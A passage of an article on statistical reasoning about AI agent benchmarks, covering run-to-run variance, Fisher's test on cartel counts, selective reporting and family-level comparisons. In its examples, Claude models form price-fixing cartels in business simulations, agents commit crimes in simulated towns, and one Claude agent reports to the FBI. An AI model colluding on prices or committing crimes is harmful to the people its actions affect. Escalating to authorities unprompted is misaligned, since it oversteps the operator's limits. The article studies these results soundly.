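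Small differences early in a run can determine whether it succeeds. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs of a Qwen model on the same bug began with 93 identical tokens. One continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, and later put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole directory, and solved the problem. The temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose the same words.

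Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. But their scaffolds never shortened the history, and they didn't test runs lasting months. Some early differences could also shrink in a shop, for instance if most agents eventually find the same cheap supplier.

### Cartels in 9 of 12 runs

Misconduct is easier to count by run than profit, because each run either contains a cartel or doesn't. In internal business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (75 percent) and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12 (33 percent), which looks like a large difference.

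*Fisher's exact test* is the permutation test for counts like these. There were 13 runs with cartels among the 24. If the model made no difference, any 12 of the 24 runs could equally well have been Fable 5's. The probability that exactly *k* of the cartel runs fall to Fable 5 is then

C(12, *k*) × C(12, 13 − *k*) / C(24, 13)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding the probabilities for *k* = 9 to 12 gives 0.050. An equally lopsided split in favor of Opus 4.8 would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10.

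This evidence is suggestive but not strong. If one more Fable 5 run had produced a cartel, the p-value would have been 0.04. Fisher's test is also conservative with small samples, and a chi-squared test gives 0.04 for the actual counts. Because one run or the choice of test determines whether the result crosses the usual threshold, it should not settle anything. If the true rates are 75 and 33 percent, Fisher's test would need about 26 runs per model for 80 percent power.

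Andon Labs had earlier seen Fable 5 initiate every cartel in five Arena runs, a result it called striking but based on few runs. If each of the three competing models had been equally likely to start a cartel, the chance of the same model starting them all would be 1 in 81 with one cartel in each of the five runs, and 1 in 3 with one cartel in each of only two runs.

Andon Labs did 24 more runs to support slightly stronger claims. The counts of 9 and 4 may come from those runs, since 12 runs of each model also make 24. The match isn't proof, because Andon Labs says the 12-run counts came from "other business simulations", not from the Arena. No separate result for the 24 runs appears to be public. Until the connection is clear, it would be a mistake to treat the two sets as independent confirmation.

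Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are both Claude models, so even a p-value of one in a million would show only that two Claude versions differ, not that Claude models collude more than GPT models.

### The run that gets published

Larger samples don't help if experimenters choose what to report after seeing the results. Statisticians call this *selection*. Experimenters can do this without meaning to mislead, because a striking run makes a better example than a dull one.

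Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI, for example, came from its shortest run in the original Vending-Bench, which lasted about 18 simulated days. In its best run, according to Backlund and Petersson, the model tracked its stock of each product, calculated average daily sales, and noticed that it sold more on weekends, a pattern the human player had missed. Both runs used the same model, prompt and scaffold. A reader who saw only the shortest run would form the opposite impression of Claude from a reader who saw only the best one.

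Emergence World has a milder form of the problem. Its published figures come from "one representative run" of each town, and Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied between runs. The figures are therefore reliable only for coarse comparisons, such as between no crime and hundreds of crimes. Nobody outside the company can tell whether another Gemini run had 300 crimes or 900, or whether the gap between two crimes in the GPT-5-mini town and none in the Claude town is more than variation between runs.

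The word "representative" also leaves it unclear how the runs were chosen. It might mean the run closest to the average, or the one that showed each town's character most clearly. Announcing a rule in advance, such as always publishing the first run, would remove this doubt. Listing the crimes and survivors for every run would be better still and would take only a few lines.

Simulated societies can be run many times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times, each for 30 simulated days with identical settings but different random seeds, and calculated intervals for every measure it reported. The paper treats the spread between runs as part of the result because of path dependence.

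Some leaderboards select the best run. The tables in the preprint *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) show each combination's best accuracy, and the charts show the range between runs as error bars. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true average, while a single run is not inflated. A model with more attempts would therefore gain an advantage. The effect on that leaderboard is probably limited, because *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of the leaderboard's entries record only one trial per task. However, one trial gives no estimate of the spread.

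### Three measures out of many

Researchers can also select which measures to report. Tekofsky analyzed the Village's chat and found that OpenAI models led on three measures of style. GPT-4o was the most cheerful, o3 had the richest vocabulary, and GPT-5 was the most formal. Six of the 12 models came from OpenAI, so she calculated the chance of OpenAI leading on any three measures as ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent.

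This is correct if each model is equally likely to win, the measures are independent, and someone picked the three before looking at the data. But the analysis covered at least nine measures, including message length, negative sentiment, contractions, emojis and slang. With equal odds, OpenAI has a 50 percent chance of leading on at least three of five independent measures, and a 91 percent chance of leading on at least three of nine. Chance alone would therefore usually produce three wins for a post to highlight.

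Which end of a measure counts as winning is another choice. GPT-5 counts as the most formal model partly because it used the least slang, but o4-mini, also from OpenAI, used the most, so OpenAI would also have won if the measure had rewarded informality. Because OpenAI made six of the 12 models, it has a 77 percent chance of holding at least one end of a random ranking, and a 46 percent chance of doing so on all three measures.

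Differences in running time may also have contributed. Agents that wrote little have noisier averages, so they are more likely to end up at either extreme. Five of OpenAI's six agents were among the eight that had run for 50 hours or less. The sixth, o3, had run for more than 200 hours. Its rich vocabulary is harder to explain as noise, because it stood out even after accounting for how much o3 had written.

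Tekofsky offered the 12.5 percent figure as a reason for caution and noted that a different OpenAI model won each measure, which is already evidence against a shared family style. A fair test would fix the three measures and their directions now and apply them to chat from later months, preferably with new models.

The claim that Claude agents lead on real-world goals is less exposed to this problem because profit was announced as the measure before the merchandise contest. But the judgment that only Claude's win in the gaming contest took skill came after that contest.

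### More runs of the same version

Even if Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a thousand times each, it would still have tested only one version from each family. Public comparisons usually include one to three versions per family.

If versions within a family vary with standard deviation *V* and runs of one version with standard deviation *R*, then the standard error of a family's average, its typical distance from the true value, is

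√(*V*² / versions + *R*² / total runs)

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. With both standard deviations at $2,000, the results are:

| Versions | Runs per version | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $2,191 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $2,010 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | $1,265 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | $1,160 |

We learn more about the family from 15 runs spread over three versions than from 100 runs of one version. The assumed $2,000 may be too low for *V*. The four Grok balances from Vending-Bench 2 have a standard deviation of about $4,800, though much of that comes from improvement over time.

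The formula treats versions as random draws, but related releases share training, so three of them may provide little more evidence than one. Someone describing only the models released so far could in principle test them all. But people also use claims about "Claude" or "Gemini" to predict the next release, and the number of existing versions limits how well they can do that.

If a permutation test treats versions as the observations and each family has three, the p-value can't go below 10 percent, even if all three Claude versions beat all three GPT versions and each has run a million times. With four versions per family, it can reach 3 percent, but only if the two families' scores don't overlap.

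Comparing families by their best model creates a further bias, because a family with more entries has more chances to produce a strong one. Fan and colleagues compare developers this way in one chart, using the strongest model each had in the test. Describing a family by its current record holder creates the same bias.

More runs on one benchmark also can't show whether its ranking holds on another. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked in the middle. On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7 had earned about $1,300 more than Sol. Both benchmarks averaged each model's results over five runs. Chance may explain part of the reversal, but the benchmarks also reward different things, which more runs wouldn't change.
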